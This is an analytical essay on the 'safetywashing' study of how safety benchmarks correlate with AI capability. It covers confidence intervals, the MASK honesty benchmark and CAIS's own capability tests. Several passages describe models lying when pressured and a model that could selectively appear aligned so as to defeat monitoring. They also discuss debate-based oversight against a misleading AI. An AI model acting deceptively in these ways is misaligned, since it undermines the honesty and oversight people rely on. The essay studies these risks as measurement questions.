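Ren and colleagues describe three ways capability work comes to look like safety work. The first is association, as people tend to accept a paper as safety research when a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. With different authors and a slightly different introduction, the same paper might be an ordinary capability paper. The second is public relations, where a company under pressure from the public or regulators reports safety metrics that rise with capability. The third is funding, since researchers seeking safety grants have a reason to describe their work as safety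 research.

They give no figures for how common any of these is, and they describe only one case in any detail, Google DeepMind's use of BBQ. The explanations are still plausible, and they don't require anyone to be dishonest. NSF had already tried to address the third by excluding safety gains that come mainly from better performance.

One remedy would be for researchers to agree on how to use a benchmark, such as by comparing safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues think such norms are too weak. Early researchers on image corruption, such as blur and noise, proposed metrics that accounted for a model's general accuracy, but later work drifted towards metrics that did not. The BBQ paper was clear about what the disambiguated questions were for, but that did not prevent the misuse. Ren and colleagues therefore want benchmarks that control for capability by design, as RMS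 calibration error does by leaving out the refinement term.

*Safetywashing* recommends that researchers report how strongly each safety benchmark correlates with capabilities, show restraint in their safety claims, and repeat the measurements as companies adopt new training techniques. Reporting the correlation takes little work compared with creating a benchmark, and it would have warned readers that several benchmarks in the table track capability. The hardest part is getting companies to stop citing favourable scores as evidence of safety.

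adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the study, limit these conclusions to "hill-climbing" benchmarks, on which researchers try to get better scores. They do not apply them to diagnostic benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached a certain level of capability. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may correlate strongly with capability and still be exactly what a regulator needs.

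### Alignment theory and scalable oversight

The study's harshest conclusion is that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine-learning safety research. adamk and colleagues use the term fairly narrowly, to mean abstract, multi-step arguments about how deep learning will behave. They still value philosophical work for spotting possible problems, and cite corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, as a success.

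Even the narrower claim goes further than the evidence. A theorist who worries that a capable system might please its users while pursuing other goals would expect capable models to do well in Chatbot Arena. The 62.1% correlation is therefore a good reason not to use Chatbot Arena to measure that risk, but not a reason to think the worry is mistaken. Ren and colleagues themselves say that current benchmarks fail to capture the unusual cases that concern theorists.

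A few weeks after the study appeared, though not in reply to it, Richard Ngo argued in *Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024) that "alignment" and "capabilities" are primarily properties of AI systems, and that people get confused when they use the words to sort research. A review of the piece agrees with him that a lot of research inevitably serves both purposes. If they are right, a correlation across models is useful information about the models, but it cannot by itself determine which projects count as safety research.

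Ren and colleagues are almost as critical of scalable oversight. They say many of its methods are repackaged ways of making models more capable that focus on improving answers to mathematics problems and other questions. As evidence, they point out that researchers increasingly use the term for process-based feedback, in which a model receives feedback on the steps of its reasoning as well as the final answer.

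Researchers who work on these methods describe a different goal. A commenter on *The Sweet Lesson*, a forum post that cites the study, explains that "scalable" means extending human-level oversight to systems with superhuman abilities. The AI researcher Stephen McAleer considers this necessary because an advanced model could selectively appear aligned, which would make monitoring by simpler models inadequate. He wants developers to build oversight methods such as debate into reinforcement learning. Noam Brown presented these arguments on McAleer's behalf in the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, though Brown disagreed with parts of it. The study's list of dubious arguments includes the opposite view, that anomaly detectors, lie detectors and other monitors could replace much of scalable oversight.

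The correlations for GPQA and QuALITY do not settle this disagreement, because they use the models' own exam scores, which are the wrong measure. Suppose a non-expert gets 35% of the GPQA questions right alone and 60% after listening to two AI systems debate the answers, while the AI systems get 70% right by themselves. Ren and colleagues used a score like the 70%. They did not measure what a researcher in scalable oversight would care about, which is the rise from 35% to 60% and whether it persists when one of the systems is trying to mislead the non-expert.

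The criticism is much stronger against a paper that claims progress on oversight but reports only that the model now answers more questions correctly. The critics acknowledge that oversight methods might help with separate safety problems, but say that current evaluations do not isolate those problems from general capability. A researcher can address this criticism by reporting how much the judge improves at a fixed level of model capability.

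### Working on what scale will not solve

In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that as computing power becomes cheaper, general methods that use it overtake clever methods designed for a fixed amount. Ren and colleagues infer from this that safety researchers should leave problems that larger models will solve anyway and work on those that will remain or get worse. On their figures, this favours work on jailbreaks, sycophancy and hazardous knowledge over misconceptions. adamk and colleagues add that this is urgent because there may be only a small compute budget for safety if AI systems begin to automate AI research.

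This repeats the neglectedness argument for the rule but adds numbers on what others are likely to solve. It also leads adamk and colleagues to a slightly surprising ideal, a training technique that makes as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability. *The Sweet Lesson* similarly argues that safety solutions should work better as compute increases. In a debate, for example, a longer exchange should make people more confident that the system is honest.

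A successful technique of this kind would raise the correlation between the benchmark it targets and general capabilities. If every developer adopted a method that made larger models harder to jailbreak, the negative correlations in the table would become positive, and researchers could move on to another problem. adamk and colleagues do not expect the 2024 figures to last. TruthfulQA scores appeared to track scale less closely when models were weaker, and they think it reasonable to predict that sycophancy scores will also come to track scale more closely.

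## What a correlation with capability does and does not show

The correlations in the 2024 study describe a particular group of released models. Ren and colleagues use these correlations to advise researchers on which benchmarks to trust and which problems to work on, but correlations alone cannot support some of that advice.

### One model before and after a change

Suppose five models, in order of increasing capability, score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 on a safety benchmark, so the capabilities correlation is 100%. A new training method then adds ten points to every model's safety score without changing its capability. The scores become 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, and the correlation is still 100%, even though the method would easily pass the 2022 check for single projects.

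A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability cannot show that a particular gain on the benchmark came from capability. If a company reports a higher TruthfulQA score for a larger model, that is little evidence of safety progress, because larger models usually score higher. Raising the score on one model without changing its results on capability tests is better evidence.

Ren and colleagues warn about the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. The opposite mistake is to think that two things are the same because they correlate. Among children aged 4 to 16, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words does not make the child taller. Similarly, two benchmarks can rank models in the same order and still measure different things.

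Ren and colleagues report a real change of this kind in the conference version of the study. Temperature tuning cut the mean calibration error of chat models from 39% to 18%, with roughly equal improvement for weak and strong models. They also found that chat models' written answers to TruthfulQA were generally more truthful than those of the corresponding base models, but that comparison is harder to interpret because chat training changes much else about a model.

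Ren and colleagues reply that norms for holding the model constant are too weak, because once a correlated metric becomes popular, researchers face strong pressure to improve it by making models more capable. The history of image-corruption research supports this, but they acknowledge that holding the model constant is still common in research on out-of-distribution detection, a form of anomaly detection. Their reply also matters less to someone reading a particular paper, who can check whether the researchers compared their methods on the same model.

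A high correlation can even make a benchmark more useful for detecting differential progress. Suppose safety scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across models. If their linear correlation with capability is 0.9, their standard deviation around the trend is 10 × √(1 − 0.9²), or 4.4 points. If the correlation is only 0.2, it is 9.8 points. A model ten points above the trend is therefore clearly unusual at the higher correlation but fairly ordinary at the lower one. Detecting progress this way requires people to report the distance from the trend, and Ren and colleagues doubt that they will.

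### Which models are in the sample

The commenter shash42 raised a different objection under adamk and colleagues' post about the study. More capable models often come out later, when developers have more safety research to draw on. Capability and safety scores could then rise together even if neither affected the other. In shash42's view, the correlations reflect the history of AI progress more than the benchmarks themselves.

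adamk, one of the study's authors, agreed that nobody should read the correlations as intrinsic or causal. The authors do not claim that they will hold for more capable models or for models with new safety techniques. adamk defended them as a practical starting point for finding out which safety problems will persist with scale.

The results for base models partly answer shash42. These models have had little or no safety training, but Ren and colleagues still found correlations with capability of 90.5% for QuALITY, 80.4% for GPQA and 70.3% for ETHICS. So safety training is probably not the main reason these benchmarks correlate with capability. It could still explain part of the correlation among chat models, especially on benchmarks for refusing harmful requests.

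The choice of models can also reverse a result. The preprint's −41.8% correlation between image classifiers' ordinary accuracy and their resistance to projected gradient descent came from models trained against attacks of very different strengths. In an appendix to the conference version, Ren and colleagues found a strong positive correlation when they looked only at models trained against two fairly strong attacks, which could change each colour value in a pixel by up to 4 or 8 steps out of 255.

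Four imaginary classifiers show how both results can be right:

| Classifier | Adversarial training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weak | 76% | 2% |
| B | Weak | 80% | 5% |
| C | Strong | 60% | 28% |
| D | Strong | 66% | 34% |

B beats A on both measures, and D beats C on both, so the correlation is 100% within each pair. Across all four, it is −60%, because stronger adversarial training improves resistance but lowers ordinary accuracy. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Anyone choosing between classifiers with the same training would want the correlation within a pair, since the correlation across all four mostly reflects the accuracy lost through stronger training.

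shash42 also noted that a benchmark's designers could lower its correlation artificially by including more models that have had safety interventions. The study's main recommendation is that designers report the correlation themselves, so this matters. An agreed list of models would help, although somebody would have to keep it up to date.

adamk thinks the method makes most sense within one class of models, meaning models made with the same mix of training techniques, or even within one family. An earlier draft of the study put more emphasis on this. The difficulty is that a single family contains few models. The largest in the study is Qwen1.5, with eight chat models, and a correlation of 0.79 among eight models is compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 0.96.

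Reasoning models complicate this further because they can use more or less compute on each answer. The 2024 study gave each model one capabilities score and counted only the compute used in training. *The Sweet Lesson* points to deliberative alignment, which combines step-by-step reasoning with a written set of principles, as a way to improve safety by using compute while the model is answering. A reasoning model therefore has a range of capability and safety scores. Researchers could hold the underlying model constant, vary how much it reasons, and see whether the two scores rise together.

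### How precise the correlations are

The main tables contain correlations for 26 chat models without any margin of error. A standard way to estimate one is Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation *r* into

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

The standard error of *z* is approximately 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models. For 26 models, this is 1/√23, or 0.209. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.409, on either side of *z*. Reversing the transformation converts its endpoints back into correlations.

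The study's limit for a low correlation is 0.40, which corresponds to a *z* of 0.424. The interval for *z* is 0.015 to 0.832, or correlations between 0.01 and 0.68. The true correlation could therefore be close to zero or as high as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. Rank correlations are slightly less precise than the formula assumes, so the real interval is a little wider, roughly 0.0 to 0.7.

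The calculation also assumes that the 26 models are independent, which they are not. Eight are sizes of Qwen1.5, three are sizes of Llama 2, and three are sizes of Falcon. Models in one family usually share training data and methods, so the eighth Qwen model adds less information than the first model from another company would. Nobody knows how many independent models the 26 are equivalent to, so the last column below uses half as an illustration.

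| Benchmark | Reported correlation | 95% interval with 26 independent models | 95% interval with 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.57 to 0.90 | 0.42 to 0.93 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.66 | 0.36 to 0.83 | 0.16 to 0.89 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 | 0.09 to 0.72 | −0.12 to 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | −0.06 to 0.64 | −0.27 to 0.75 |
| GCG jailbreaks | −0.28 | −0.60 to 0.12 | −0.72 to 0.32 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.84 to −0.38 | −0.89 to −0.19 |
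| WMDP, biosecurity | −0.88 | −0.94 to −0.74 | −0.96 to −0.63 |

The strong correlations hold even if the sample counts as only 13 models. MT-Bench's correlation with capability stays above 0.40, and those for sycophancy and WMDP stay negative. The correlations in the middle of the table are much less certain. AdvGLUE's could be anywhere from low to as high as the correlation between SAT and ACT mathematics scores.

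With 26 independent models, a benchmark's whole confidence interval lies above 0.40 only if its reported correlation is at least 0.68. Ren and colleagues say developers can improve nine of the benchmarks through capability or compute alone, and six of those meet that standard: QuALITY, ETHICS, ANLI, TruthfulQA, MT-Bench and GPQA. The whole interval lies below 0.40 only if the reported correlation is about 0.01 or less. The correlations for Discrim-Eval and CrowS-Pairs are both well above that, so the study can't show that either has a low correlation in models generally.

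These intervals matter because Ren and colleagues want to advise people on what future models will and won't fix, and for that purpose the 26 models they studied are a small sample of a population that keeps changing. The intervals would be irrelevant to a statement about only those 26 models, since the study did not draw them at random and they included many of the important open models of their time.

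The conference version gives some idea of how much the figures change with the choice of models and benchmarks. It uses 22 chat models, all of them in the preprint's list, and a slightly different set of capability benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Preprint, 26 chat models | Conference version, 22 chat models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% | 83% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 58% |
| ETHICS, deontology | 38.8% | 41% |
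| Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 40% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | −37.3% | 29% |

TruthfulQA's correlation with capability hardly changes between the two versions. The correlation for the deontology questions crosses the 40% limit, which matters only to someone who treats that limit as a real boundary. The change in BBQ's correlation is probably too large for four missing models to explain. A difference in scoring is more likely, as with MACHIAVELLI, where the two versions also give opposite signs.

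### Low correlations are easy to get

If a benchmark scored 26 models at random, its measured correlation with capability would be below 40% about 98 times in 100, which would pass the study's test. Passing is therefore very weak evidence that a benchmark measures safety or anything else.

Ren and colleagues accept this. They write that a low correlation "does not necessarily speak to the quality of the benchmark", and repeat the warning when they discuss bias. In the conference version, they say a low correlation could mean that the dataset is flawed, for example because it has too little data to detect small changes, or that it measures a different aspect entirely.

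The first problem is easy to calculate. Statisticians define a test's reliability as the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences and not from chance. If the capabilities score has very little noise, then approximately

measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

A short test can make a safety property look less correlated with capability than it is. For example, a property might have a true correlation of 0.8 with capability, on a test where models get about half the questions right and their true scores have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 80 questions, chance adds noise with a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. The reliability is then 9 / (9 + 31.25), or 0.22, and the measured correlation is 0.38, which Ren and colleagues would call low. With 800 questions of the same kind, the reliability rises to 0.74 and the measured correlation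 to 0.69, slightly above the average correlation between two capability benchmarks.

Some of the study's correlations look different when its benchmarks are divided into parts. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise invented statements. Among chat models, its correlation with capability is 56.7% overall, 89.2% for dialogues and 18.4% for questions and answers. Discrim-Eval's correlation of 33.2% is based on the largest bias score for any group. For one of its age comparisons, the correlation is 14.6% among base models and −43.2% among chat models. These differences may be real, but noise could produce many of them, and a single correlation for the whole benchmark hides them.

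A benchmark can also have a low correlation with capability because it is too easy. Ren and colleagues found that most models scored around 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral judgement. Its 46.7% correlation among chat models therefore depends on tiny differences between nearly perfect scores. A harder test of the same property might correlate much more or much less strongly with capability.

Benchmark designers need other evidence alongside a low correlation. They could run the benchmark twice to see whether the results are similar, and try a method that ought to improve the property being measured to see whether the score rises. It is harder to find out whether better scores mean less harm outside the test. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and identifies technical, epistemic and sociotechnical shortcomings.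 It recommends following established risk-management principles, using robust probabilistic metrics, and applying measurement theory to connect a benchmark's purpose with the world outside it. A capabilities correlation helps with only a small part of this, since it relates one test to other tests.

### Safety that improves too slowly

The advice to leave correlated problems to future models assumes that those models will improve enough to solve them. In one passage of the conference version, Ren and colleagues write that once a correlation is high enough, further work on the benchmark is unnecessary because greater capability will solve it automatically. They are more careful in their discussion, where they write that more capable models will do better on some correlated tasks without completely solving them, and that such cases warrant further safety work.

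The careful version is right, because a correlation doesn't measure how fast safety improves as compute grows. Suppose a model's rate of dangerous errors halves whenever training compute grows tenfold. The correlation between compute and safety is then 100%, but going from 16 errors per thousand uses to one takes four halvings, which require 10,000 times as much compute. If each new model has half the error rate of the one before but gets five times as much use, it makes 2.5 times as many errors in total.

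Ren and colleagues partly address this by considering a benchmark's slope as well as its correlation. The commenter nostalgebraist asked under adamk and colleagues' post what they meant by the word, since their methods section never mentions it. In an ordinary regression,

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of the safety scores / standard deviation of the capabilities scores)

When the correlation is known and the capabilities scores are on a fixed scale, the only new information in the slope is the spread of the safety scores. nostalgebraist suggested either reporting that spread directly or using the slope alone, because a benchmark is useful for safetywashing if its score rises a lot when capability rises.

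adamk largely agreed, while speaking only for himself or herself among the authors. They had concentrated on correlations to have one standard metric for all the benchmarks. If a group of models with very different capabilities all get similar safety scores, adamk added, a targeted safety method will usually stand out, so capability gains won't obscure it. This is usually true in practice, in adamk's view, but not always.

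The slopes in the preprint are hard to interpret because Ren and colleagues don't give units. They report 38.2 for TruthfulQA among chat models and 30.8 among base models. These figures can't be percentage points per unit of the capabilities score, because chat models' capabilities scores span more than twelve units. A slope of 38.2 would then imply a difference of over 400 points on a test with a maximum score of 100.

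Even when safety benchmark scores rise steeply with capability, the trend is reassuring only if the benchmark covers the cases that matter. adamk and colleagues note that a benchmark with a high correlation may not capture the property people care about, or how that property might diverge from capability. For example, a model could learn to answer every TruthfulQA question correctly and still lie when it had an incentive to.

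### The minus sign on hazardous knowledge

The biosecurity section of WMDP has a −87.5% correlation with capability, one of the strongest in the study. The sign is negative only because wrong answers improve a model's WMDP score. Anyone who knows a model's capabilities score can predict its approximate position on that section.

Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is hard to use for safetywashing, but it does not clearly meet their definition of AI safety, which also requires goals to be "empirically separable" from general capability. Among these 26 models, hazardous knowledge is barely separable from general capability. A benchmark with a correlation of +87.5% would have failed for that reason.

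The two verdicts are compatible, but the study's vocabulary makes them easy to confuse. Ren and colleagues refer to the "low capabilities and compute correlations" of Sycophancy, whose correlation is −66.8%. Reporting the correlation's strength and direction separately would be clearer. The strength shows how closely a benchmark follows capability, and the direction shows whether more capable models do better or worse.

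WMDP's negative correlation with capability might not last either. shash42 pointed out that benchmarks for weapons risk could start to show a positive correlation if developers begin to use techniques such as unlearning. Suppose the companies with the most capable models remove hazardous knowledge from them, while weaker models keep theirs. The most capable models would then have the best WMDP scores. By the study's usual interpretation, the benchmark would now be liable to safetywashing, even though its questions were the same and the models had become safer in this respect.

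Comparing each model with the usual trend avoids the problem. Suppose models that score 70% on a general knowledge exam usually answer 60% of the hazardous questions correctly. A model that scores 70% on the exam but only 35% on the hazardous questions is 25 points below the trend. This is differential progress, and the calculation is the same whether the correlation is positive or negative. The 2022 check for single projects works the same way, so it is a better test of a claim about WMDP than the benchmark's correlation.

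### MASK: honesty without accuracy

In their 2024 post, adamk and colleagues applied the division of truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty to benchmark design, and suggested building a benchmark for honesty or calibration alone. CAIS built one for honesty the following year with the company Scale AI. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that many supposed tests of honesty actually measure accuracy.

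MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) has more than 1,500 examples, which people collected and checked by hand. In the basic procedure, researchers first ask questions that bring out what the model believes. They then put it under pressure to lie and check whether its statement contradicts that belief.

Suppose a drug trial failed, and a company has told an AI system to promote the drug. Four imaginary models could respond as follows:

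| Model | Belief without pressure | Statement under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | The trial failed | The trial failed | Yes | Yes |
| L | The trial failed | The trial succeeded | Yes | No |
| M | The trial succeeded | The trial succeeded | No | Yes |
| N | The trial succeeded | The trial failed | No | No |

MASK distinguishes between K, L, M and N. An ordinary factual test, without any pressure, would give K and L the same score. A test that compared only the statement under pressure with the truth would give N a good score, even though it tried to lie and was right by accident, and would give M a bad score for an honest mistake.

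*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a paper on making models more honest by altering their internal activity, lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark:

- Some examples test whether the model will misreport a widely documented fact because of the situation it is in.
- In others, the system prompt (a developer's instructions to the model) privately supplies the facts but encourages a false story for the user.
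- "Doubling down" examples test whether the model defends a falsehood it has already told.
- The model may have an opportunity to invent or manipulate statistics.
- It may receive a partial draft that contains falsehoods, with a request to continue it.
- The last kind asks it directly to produce disinformation.

The examples with privately supplied facts need no separate questions about belief, because the facts are already in the prompt. They also remove much of a stronger model's advantage in knowledge. If the weaker model can read the prompt properly, the remaining difference is mostly in how the two models use the facts.

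In the MASK study, Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most leading models of the time did well on truthfulness benchmarks but had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure and got low honesty scores. This supports the criticism of TruthfulQA better than a correlation alone could, because it shows that models can do well on truthfulness tests and still lie, which is the failure many people would expect such tests to detect.

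The study also found that simple methods, including representation engineering, could make models more honest. This suggests that the benchmark's low correlation with capability is not just due to noise, since random scores would not respond reliably to a sensible intervention. A researcher would still have to test capabilities before and after the intervention to see whether it changed them.

The separation has limits. MASK treats what a model says without pressure as its belief, so a model that told the same lie with and without pressure would look honest. A weak model may also have no stable belief to contradict. If it gives different answers each time, its statement under pressure shows confusion more than dishonesty, and it would do better on a score that counted only lies. Capability could then affect the honesty score even though it isn't part of the definition of honesty.

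More capable models may also be better at recognising that a prompt calls for a lie and at producing a convincing one. "Not more honest" could mean that size and honesty are unrelated, or that larger models are less honest, similar to what the 2024 study found for sycophancy. In the second case, MASK would correlate negatively with capability, as WMDP does. It would still be hard to use for safetywashing, and a developer could show progress by making a model more honest than others of the same capability.

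## Whether CAIS's own capability benchmarks break the rule

CAIS advises safety researchers to avoid work on general capabilities, yet it helped build one of the best-known tests of them. Humanity's Last Exam, which CAIS and Scale AI released in early 2025, measures how well AI systems answer expert-level academic questions. Hendrycks and his co-authors have written that benchmarks speed up the research they measure. If they are right, the exam has probably sped up capability research. Nobody has measured by how much, and whether CAIS has broken the rule depends both on that amount and on which version of the rule one applies.

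### The tests and who made them

Hendrycks and his co-authors released the capability benchmarks MMLU in 2020 and MATH in 2021, before CAIS began in 2022. Both came out before Hendrycks published the rule, so they can't have broken it. The host of The Cognitive Revolution counted them among the longest-lived benchmarks in the field when introducing him in the podcast interview *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. They are relevant here because they show what developers do with a popular benchmark.

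By 2025, models were getting nearly perfect scores on these older tests, so the tests no longer showed which model was better. Scale AI calls this "benchmark saturation". CAIS and Scale AI therefore asked experts for questions that the leading models could not answer. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them active researchers or professors. From more than 70,000 trial questions, the organisers sent 13,000 to expert reviewers and kept 3,000. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o1 got 8.0% of the questions right.

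CAIS researchers worked on two more capability measures later that year. The Remote Labor Index, another project with Scale AI, gives AI agents real freelance jobs, such as design or data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and co-authors from many institutions, scores models on ten of these abilities, with a well-educated adult as the standard.

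| Measure | Year | Makers | What it measures | An early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | Hendrycks and co-authors | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3: 43.9% |
| MATH | 2021 | Hendrycks and co-authors | Competition mathematics | Best model: under 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | CAIS and Scale AI | Expert academic questions | o1: 8.0% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2025 | CAIS and Scale AI | Paid freelance projects | Best agent: 2.5% |
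| *A Definition of AGI* | 2025 | Hendrycks and co-authors | Ten mental abilities | GPT-5: 57% |

### The charge in CAIS's own terms

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended benchmarks as a way for safety researchers to influence the future. They wrote that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and tractable and "spur large community research efforts". In their x-risk sheet for adversarial training, they listed "field-building through creating a metric" among the benefits. Ren and colleagues open their 2024 study by quoting the computer scientist David Patterson, who said that benchmarks shape a field "for better or worse". They add that commonly used benchmarks affect where research effort, funding and other resources go.

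If a good test of honesty draws researchers to work on honesty, a good test of expert reasoning should draw them to work on reasoning, which Hendrycks counts as a general capability. Anyone who values CAIS's safety benchmarks because they attract safety research has to accept that its capability benchmarks probably attract capabilities research.

Summer Yue, then director of research at Scale AI, CAIS's partner on the exam, said that it "provides a roadmap for future research and development" by identifying gaps in AI's reasoning. Scale AI sells data and technology for building AI systems, so it has no reason to avoid saying this. Her remark isn't CAIS policy, but it shows that one of the exam's two makers expected developers to use it to improve their models.

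*A Definition of AGI* may be even more useful than an exam score to developers who want to build AGI, because it gives each model a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of a single number. Long-term memory is among the worst weaknesses. Developers could use the profile as a list of what to work on next.

Critics have complained about capability benchmarks mostly in forum comments, and they rarely single out CAIS. In *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, Charlie Steiner wrote that knowing how good models are at machine-learning tasks was not very valuable for his own work. It seemed much more valuable to someone building an AI to do machine-learning research, who could use a benchmark to see where to improve. His question was about benchmarks of machine-learning tasks, not Humanity's Last Exam.

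Another forum commenter called benchmarks a core method of increasing capabilities. After some argument, the commenter limited the claim to benchmarks of things AI companies have a reason to optimise, which would still cover Humanity's Last Exam. The commenter mentioned Hendrycks only to joke that releasing a benchmark with errors had been a clever move. The case against CAIS in particular is therefore stronger in its own publications than in its critics' writing.

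### The exam on the x-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the x-risk sheet to reveal side effects like these, and three of its yes-or-no questions are easy to apply to the exam.

The box for question 11 probably needs a tick, because the question covers tasks that capability researchers usually study, and answering academic questions is plainly one of them. Anyone who holds that benchmarks spur research would find it hard to argue that the exam only measures progress.

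Question 12, on research into general abilities such as reasoning, is the clearest of the three, because a test can help such research without itself improving any model. Yue's description of the exam as a roadmap nearly amounts to answering yes to this question.

Question 13 is about whether ability or education predicts the skill in people. Experts wrote the exam's questions for other experts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), an article for policy readers from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, says that most college students would not even understand them. A doctorate in the right subject would help enormously, so the answer is yes again.

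MMLU and MATH would get the same three ticks. The Remote Labor Index would get at least the first two, since its jobs require planning and long sequences of decisions. The answer to question 13 is less clear for this benchmark, because a good animator or product designer may have little formal education.

Three ticks do not disqualify a project, since the sheet has no pass mark. Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote the sheet for work that is supposed to reduce existential risk, so the exam's makers could still argue in question 9 that the exam improves safety more than capabilities. That argument would hold only if the defences below succeed.

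### Information for policymakers

The exam's makers defend it mainly as a source of information. Phan and colleagues write that it gives scientists and policymakers a "common reference point" for judging what AI can do, which helps them discuss where the technology is going, what its risks are and how to govern it. When the results came out, Hendrycks said that nobody could predict how quickly models would advance. He recalled that few people had expected MATH scores to rise from under 10% to over 90% in three years.

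Someone who replied to Steiner made this argument more specifically, saying that a government needs a way to define thresholds if it wants to restrict or slow AI. The commenter also thought that most policymakers doubt AI will be a big deal, and that a measurement could change their minds.

The 2024 study supports part of the defence. Ren and colleagues call a benchmark an implicit competition, but they say that its diagnostic information can guide policy. For example, a rapid rise in scores on a test written by professors would give a legislator who wrongly thinks AI can only handle schoolwork a good reason to reconsider.

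Information is useful for policy only if it would change somebody's decision, and the exam is not especially well suited to providing such information. A model's knowledge of hummingbird anatomy doesn't show whether it can help someone make a weapon or do an accountant's job. Phan and colleagues write that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with a single checkable answer, but would not by itself indicate AGI or an ability to do research independently. A University of Sydney article (2026) similarly says that a model that does brilliantly on the exam may still struggle with ordinary users' work, partly because mathematics makes up 41% of the questions.

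The Remote Labor Index has a much better claim to be useful for policy. If agents could complete 2.5% of a set of freelance projects one year and 40% a few years later, a labour ministry would have a direct reason to expect trouble for freelancers. A test of hazardous knowledge similarly bears directly on whether to release a model. The Center for AI Policy's article shows that the exam reached people who work on policy, but a description of the test is not evidence that its scores have changed any law.

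The exam has probably been more useful to forecasters. Phan and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that scores could plausibly pass 50% by the end of the year. In July, xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a system that runs several AI agents in parallel, scored 50.7% on the text-only questions. This was an early public sign that the forecast was roughly right, though an imperfect one because it excluded the questions with images. It gave people who expected very slow progress a reason to reconsider.

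Even if the information is valuable, CAIS did not have to publish the questions to provide it. CAIS and Scale AI could have kept all of them private, tested each new model themselves and published only the scores. Policymakers would have learned nearly as much, and developers would have found it harder to use the exam in their own work. Instead, CAIS and Scale AI published most of the questions and held back a small subset to check whether models have merely memorised the public ones. Publication does let outsiders look for mistakes, and Scale AI ran a bug bounty that paid people to find them. But the need to inform policymakers does not fully explain the decision to publish.

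Ren and colleagues' doubts about norms for using safety benchmarks apply here too. Calling the exam a tool for policymakers will not stop developers from training models to score well on it. The University of Sydney article says this has already happened and calls the exam "a target to optimise against".

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano makes a more general case for sharing what models can and cannot do, despite the risk of speeding up AI. He particularly favours sharing when the main risk is faster progress on agents built from language models, because people can understand the separate tasks that the parts of such agents carry out. This argument would apply better to the Remote Labor Index than to the exam, which mostly tests single answers. Christiano never accepted the strict version of the rule, so he can take this position more easily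 than Hendrycks, who defended that version.

### What a test contributes to training

Another defence is that a test is not a training method. Hendrycks's own work shows the difference. As an undergraduate, he developed the GELU, a small mathematical function that many neural networks apply inside their layers. The GELU becomes part of any network that uses it, whereas testing a network on Humanity's Last Exam does not change the network.

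The defence works fairly well for the exam. Three thousand questions on unrelated subjects are too few to teach a model much beyond the answers to those questions, and testing the model on the private subset should show whether it has only memorised them.

MATH would have failed the strict version of the rule, had the rule existed when the benchmark was released. Of its 12,500 problems, 7,500 were a training set, and every problem came with a worked solution that developers could use to teach a model to reason step by step. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) also introduced a large collection of additional material for teaching models the basics of mathematics. Hendrycks and his co-authors were openly doing ordinary capability research, and one of their stated aims was to increase accuracy on the benchmark.

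OpenAI used the MATH training set as intended. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that data from it was mixed into GPT-4's training to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. This data was a tiny fraction of the total, so it would be wrong to credit MATH with most of GPT-4's ability. But the report is direct evidence that part of a benchmark by Hendrycks went into a leading model.

A benchmark can also improve models when none of its questions enter the training data, because developers use it to choose between methods. Suppose a company tries ten changes to its training. Their true effects on general capability average zero, with a standard deviation of one point. If the company could measure these effects perfectly and always kept the best change, it would gain about 1.54 points on average, which is the expected maximum of ten draws from a normal distribution. With an imperfect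 test, the expected gain is roughly

expected gain = *r* × 1.54 points

where *r* is the correlation between the test results and the true effects.

| Correlation between the test and the true effects | Expected gain from keeping the best-scoring change |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.31 points |
| 0.5 | 0.77 points |
| 0.8 | 1.23 points |
| 1.0 | 1.54 points |

A better benchmark can speed up capability research even though it only measures models. An old benchmark on which every model scores above 90% might have a correlation of 0.2, because its scores barely differ between good changes and bad ones. Replacing it with one that has a correlation of 0.5 would more than double the company's gain from the same ten experiments.

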